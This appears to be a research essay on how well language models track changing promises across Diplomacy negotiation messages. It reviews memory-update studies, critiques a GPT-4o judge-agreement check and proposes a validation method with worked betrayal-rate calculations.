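A language model that keeps a promise ledger has to work out how each message affects a promise and remember the latest version while older ones are still in its prompt. Researchers have tested this kind of memory thoroughly, and recent models do well at it over conversations as short as a Diplomacy phase. But researchers have hardly tested how well models work out a message's effect on a promise, and no published study appears to have given a current model a phase of Diplomacy and scored its record of which promises changed.

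### Remembering the latest of many values

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, had models read a stream of updates to 46 categories, such as "visual art" or "landform", and then name the last value of each. Each category received between 3 and 400 values. Accuracy fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of that number, and when models erred, they typically gave a value that a later update had replaced. Telling the models to forget earlier values barely helped.

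Accuracy also depended on how many categories the model had to report. With input length held constant, Llama 4 Maverick was almost always right when it reported two categories, but its accuracy was below 5 percent when it reported all 46. An analyst should therefore ask a model about one pair of powers at a time rather than the whole board.

Chattaraj and Raj (2026) ran a similar test on 39 models in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, asking for either the first value or the latest. All 39 did worse on the latest. On average, they named it correctly 94 percent of the time when each category had three values and 3 percent of the time when it had 300. In 56 percent of the errors on latest values, the model gave an earlier value from the right category, and it almost never invented one. A tracker that made this error would report a promise that France had made but since changed, which is harder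 to notice than an invented promise.

Newer models have largely overcome the simple form of this weakness, as Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Changes*, show with tasks of increasing difficulty:

| Task | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Name an identifier that has had 256 earlier values | GPT-4o 3 or 4 of 36, depending on settings; DeepSeek V4 Pro 34; GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 36 |
| Make a booking after overrides and withdrawals | Claude Sonnet 5 88 of 96; GPT-5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 92; Gemini 3.1 Pro 95 |
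| Find an item after 2,048 logged operations | GPT-5.6 Sol 9 of 40; Claude Opus 4.8 18 |
| Find the same item when given the current state | GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 40 of 40 |

In the booking task, a model must follow requirements for several projects while later instructions override or withdraw earlier ones. Every answer that the scoring program could read was correct. The remaining answers were in the wrong format, cut off or lost to technical failures.

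The third task is much harder because the operations move items among 16 slots and each operation starts from the result of earlier ones, so one mistake can make the final answer wrong. In one example from Guo and colleagues, Opus 4.8 traced an item correctly through 210 moves and then got the next one wrong.

Promises in a Diplomacy phase are more like the first two tasks. A promise may change two or three times, and the changes seldom form a long chain. Guo and colleagues also tested shorter dialogues of 24 exchanges, in which a value had changed once or four times. Some updates changed only one field of a record, much as a player might change a destination without repeating the rest of the deal. GPT-4o answered all 720 of these prompts correctly. GPT-6 Astra checked a sample of 50 labels and agreed with all of them. *LongMemEval* (2024), an older test of chat assistants, includes such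 updates among five memory abilities and reports large drops in performance, but it predates all the reasoning models in the table.

### Why an old value can win

A model that returns an old value often still holds the new one. Guo and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal state, on Qwen2.5-7B. When the model answered with an old value, the probe still gave the current value an average probability of 85 percent. The model seems to fail at choosing between values that are all still available to it.

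Guo and colleagues explain this with a simplified model that gives each value $j$ an attention score $s_j$. The odds that it picks the current value $c$ over any of $k$ old ones are

$$\frac{e^{s_c/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} e^{s_j/T}}$$

where $T$ controls how strongly the scores affect the choice. Suppose the current value scores $3T$ more than each old one. Against one old value its chance is about 95 percent, and against four it is about 83 percent, although nothing about the current value has changed.

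In four pilot cases of the operations task, GPT-5.6 Sol went from no correct answers to four when the researchers inserted an accurate record of the state before the last 512 operations. This is a reason to give the tracker the current ledger with each new message, much as booking assistants carry their stored state forward. But the record in that test was always right, and a tracker that relies on its own ledger will carry any mistake forward. It is therefore worth having a second model read the full conversation and flag any entries it disagrees with.

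### Tracking what two negotiators have agreed

*Agreement Tracking for Multi-Issue Negotiation Dialogues* (Mannekote, Dorr and Boyer, 2023) describes the closest published task to keeping a running record of promises. In 105 dialogues, an employer and a job candidate negotiate over salary, hours, pension and three other issues. After each turn, the tracker must list the terms that both sides have accepted.

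The best version of T5, a small language model, got the whole list right 56 percent of the time. A rule-based program got it right 50 percent of the time even though Mannekote and colleagues gave it the correct label for every offer, acceptance and rejection, so understanding each sentence is not enough. The program probably fell short partly because it erased all open offers as soon as either side rejected anything, while real negotiators often turn down one term and accept another.

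Mannekote and colleagues infer that most of T5's errors were agreements it missed. In ending A of the constructed example, such an error would make a renegotiation look like a betrayal.

T5 is tiny by today's standards, and a current model would presumably do much better. But the rule-based program has no step for removing an agreement from the list, so even a perfect score for the program would not show whether a tracker can follow withdrawals.

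### Five errors to test for

The following exchanges are invented. In each one France has already promised England that the Brest fleet will go to the Mid-Atlantic.

| Error | Exchange | Wrong record | Correct record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returning a superseded promise | France announces the Channel, then adds, "The Mid-Atlantic was such a nice plan" | Mid-Atlantic promise standing | Withdrawn |
| Treating a proposal as accepted | France: "Brest to the Channel instead?" England: "Interesting idea" | Mid-Atlantic promise replaced | Standing |
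| Missing a withdrawal without a keyword | France: "Spain looks tempting, so Brest is off to Gascony" | Mid-Atlantic promise standing | Withdrawn |
| Attaching "yes" to the wrong proposal | France suggests the Channel, then asks, "And will you leave Belgium alone?" England: "Yes" | Channel proposal accepted | Belgium accepted, Channel still open |
| Reading messages in the light of the orders | France: "I may need to rethink the west." It then orders Brest to the Channel | Mid-Atlantic promise withdrawn | Standing, then violated |

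GPT-4o is prone to the first error when someone mentions an old value again in ambiguous words. When Guo and colleagues had users say they were "still thinking about" a preference they had since changed, GPT-4o returned an old preference in 19 percent of 600 dialogues. It never did so when the user said plainly that the earlier choice was no longer current. Not all of these old-preference answers are clear mistakes, because a reader could take the ambiguous wording as a renewed preference, but Diplomacy players are at least as vague.

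A model can mistake a proposal for an agreement or miss a later confirmation. The first judge in Duffy and colleagues' program counts "Let's ..." as a promise, so it may record a deal that the other side never accepted. Opus 4.8 missed confirmations in a version of the operations task where some moves took effect only after a later line confirmed them. In the example that Guo and colleagues print, it overlooked a confirmation 131 lines after the original entry. It answered 12 of 17 questions about such moves correctly, compared with 16 of 17 when each move took effect on the line where it was entered. The sample is too small to show that waiting for confirmation caused the difference.

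The booking results are weak evidence that models can follow withdrawals without a keyword, because each withdrawal in that task names the instruction it cancels. France's message about Gascony mentions neither the promise nor the Mid-Atlantic. To detect that withdrawal, the tracker has to apply the rule that a fleet can take only one order.

Linking a "yes" to the proposal it accepts is probably harder for a model than understanding either message alone. After training on ten dialogues, T5 identified the offers, acceptances and rejections in 74 percent of utterances, but its list of agreements was right only 20 percent of the time.

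### Fixing the ledger before showing the orders

Someone who knows that France took the Channel will find hints of it in France's earlier messages. A tracker that treats those hints as warnings will record a silent defection as an open retraction. Knowing the outcome can also bias a tracker against France, leading it to read a loose suggestion as a firm promise because France did the opposite. Nobody appears to have measured how often language models make these mistakes.

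The remedy is to complete the ledger from the messages alone and save it before any person or model sees the orders. If each entry lists the orders that would keep the promise, an ordinary program can compare them with the orders actually submitted, without any further interpretation of the promise.

Duffy and colleagues partly separate interpreting promises from checking whether they were kept, since only their second judge receives the orders. But that judge must still interpret messages such as "let's keep the Channel quiet" after receiving the fleet's orders.

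The tracker's input should also exclude messages from later phases, where England may complain of a betrayal. When the tracker is working on France's promises to England, its input should exclude France's messages to Germany too, because they can make an innocent remark to England look like a warning. The analyst can compare the conversations once the ledger is complete.

### What the judge check by Duffy and colleagues measures

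To test how reliable their judging was, Duffy and colleagues had GPT-4o judge 50 messages three times at different temperatures, a setting that controls how much chance affects its choice of words. The three runs agreed on 84 percent of the messages, and Cohen's kappa was 0.5.

Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if the judges kept their overall habits but assigned labels at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Putting in the published figures gives

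$$0.5=\frac{0.84-p_e}{1-p_e}\quad\Rightarrow\quad p_e=0.68$$

The judges would thus have agreed on about two-thirds of the messages by chance, and they achieved half of the possible improvement on that.

Chance agreement this high means that most messages received the same label. Suppose two judges each mark a share $q$ of the messages as promises. Their chance agreement is then $q^2+(1-q)^2$, which equals 0.68 when $q$ is 0.2 or 0.8. If it is 0.2, each judge finds 10 promises in the 50 messages, and they have only 6 in common. Agreement on the 36 messages that neither marks makes up most of the 84 percent. (Duffy and colleagues do not explain how they combined three judges into one kappa, so this reconstruction is approximate.)

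With so few messages, the 95 percent interval for kappa runs from roughly 0.2 to 0.8. The measured agreement also depends on the statistic used. Li and colleagues prefer Gwet's AC1, which also corrects for chance, because it is less sensitive to uneven labels. AC1 would be about 0.76 on the reconstructed figures.

Whichever statistic is used, the check measures whether the judges agree, not whether they are right. All three judges were GPT-4o with the same instructions, and no human labelled the messages. If GPT-4o doesn't recognize a retraction, it will probably miss it at every temperature, and all three judges will agree. The check also seems to cover only the first judge, because it used messages rather than pairs of promises and orders.

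### A better validation

A proper test needs human labels for changes to promises, but the experts in Wongkamjan and colleagues' study judged lies. Li and colleagues' study is a useful guide to the labelling. Three experts labelled 128 Diplomacy messages by negotiation tactic, and the researchers measured the experts' agreement (an average AC1 of 0.68) before comparing language models with them. Paid crowd workers agreed with the experts less than the models did, which suggests using labellers who know the game.

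For promises, the labellers should work on whole phases and fill in the ledger independently, without seeing the orders. They can then settle their differences and record any cases they can't agree on. A tracker should not lose points for choosing either of two readings that experts found equally good.

A random sample of phases would probably contain too few retractions. If a tracker finds 80 percent of them, researchers need about 60 retractions to estimate that figure to within 10 percentage points. If one promise in twenty is retracted, labellers would have to go through about 1,200 promises to find that many. Researchers can reduce the labelling by searching for phases with known revisions and adding scripted ones like the exchanges above, but they also need to report results for a random sample to show how often the tracker reports retractions that didn't happen.

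The tracker needs several scores:

- **State at the deadline.** Researchers should report how many entries are right and how many phases are right in every entry. The two can differ widely. The T5 tracker that got 56 percent of its lists exactly right scored 0.83 on F1, a measure that gives credit for partly correct lists.
- **Each transition.** The tracker has to find the right entry, the right step and the right message. Choosing a message two minutes too late can turn a fair warning into a useless one.
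- **Recall for retractions.** If 80 of 100 promises never change, a tracker that ignores every change is still right about 80 of them, but it finds none of the retractions.
- **Betrayal rates.** Researchers should calculate these from the human ledger and from the tracker's ledger, under each rule for what binds.

They should also run the tracker again with the orders visible. The number of entries that change would show how much hindsight affects the tracker's output.

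### How missed retractions inflate a betrayal rate

Suppose a power makes 100 promises. It keeps 70, openly withdraws 20 without the promisee's consent, and silently breaks 10. It doesn't carry out any of the withdrawn promises. Under the last-statement rule, the true betrayal rate is 10 percent.

Now suppose the tracker misses half of the withdrawals. Ten withdrawn promises stay in the ledger as standing, the orders depart from them, and the tracker reports 20 betrayals instead of 10. For other values, let $w$ be the share of promises that the power withdraws and doesn't carry out, $d$ the share it silently breaks, and $r$ the tracker's recall for retractions. The reported rate is

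$$R_{\text{reported}}=d+(1-r)\,w$$

With a recall of 90 percent the tracker would report 12 betrayals, and with a recall of zero it would report 30.

The damage depends on the rule. If 16 of the 20 withdrawals left the promisee enough time to react, the same tracker gives these results:

| Binding statement | True betrayals | Reported betrayals |
|---|---|---|
| Every statement | 30 | 30 |
| Last accepted version | 30 | 30 |
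| Last statement with usable notice | 14 | 22 |
| Last statement to the promisee | 10 | 20 |

The third row assumes that the tracker misses half of the timely withdrawals and half of the late ones. Missing a withdrawal makes no difference under the first two rules, because they count a withdrawal as a betrayal anyway. Only the rules that give credit for a warning need a good tracker.

The error also affects only players who give warnings, and it can reverse a ranking, just as a change of rule can. A second power that breaks 15 of its 100 promises without warning and withdraws none has a rate of 15 percent. That is worse than the first power's true rate of 10 percent but better than the 20 percent reported for the first power.

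A tracker can also report the correct betrayal rate while misclassifying individual promises. If it counts 5 of the first power's 20 withdrawals as betrayals and 5 of that power's 10 silent defections as withdrawals, it still reports 10 betrayals but has misclassified 10 promises. Researchers therefore need to check individual entries as well as the total.

If a tracker reports no false withdrawals, researchers can use its known recall to correct the betrayal rate. A tracker that finds 10 withdrawals with a recall of 50 percent has probably missed another 10 and counted them as betrayals, so subtracting those from its 20 reported betrayals leaves 10. The correction works only if the recall was measured on similar games, since a tracker tested on three-round games between language models may miss far more withdrawals in the hurried chat of human players.
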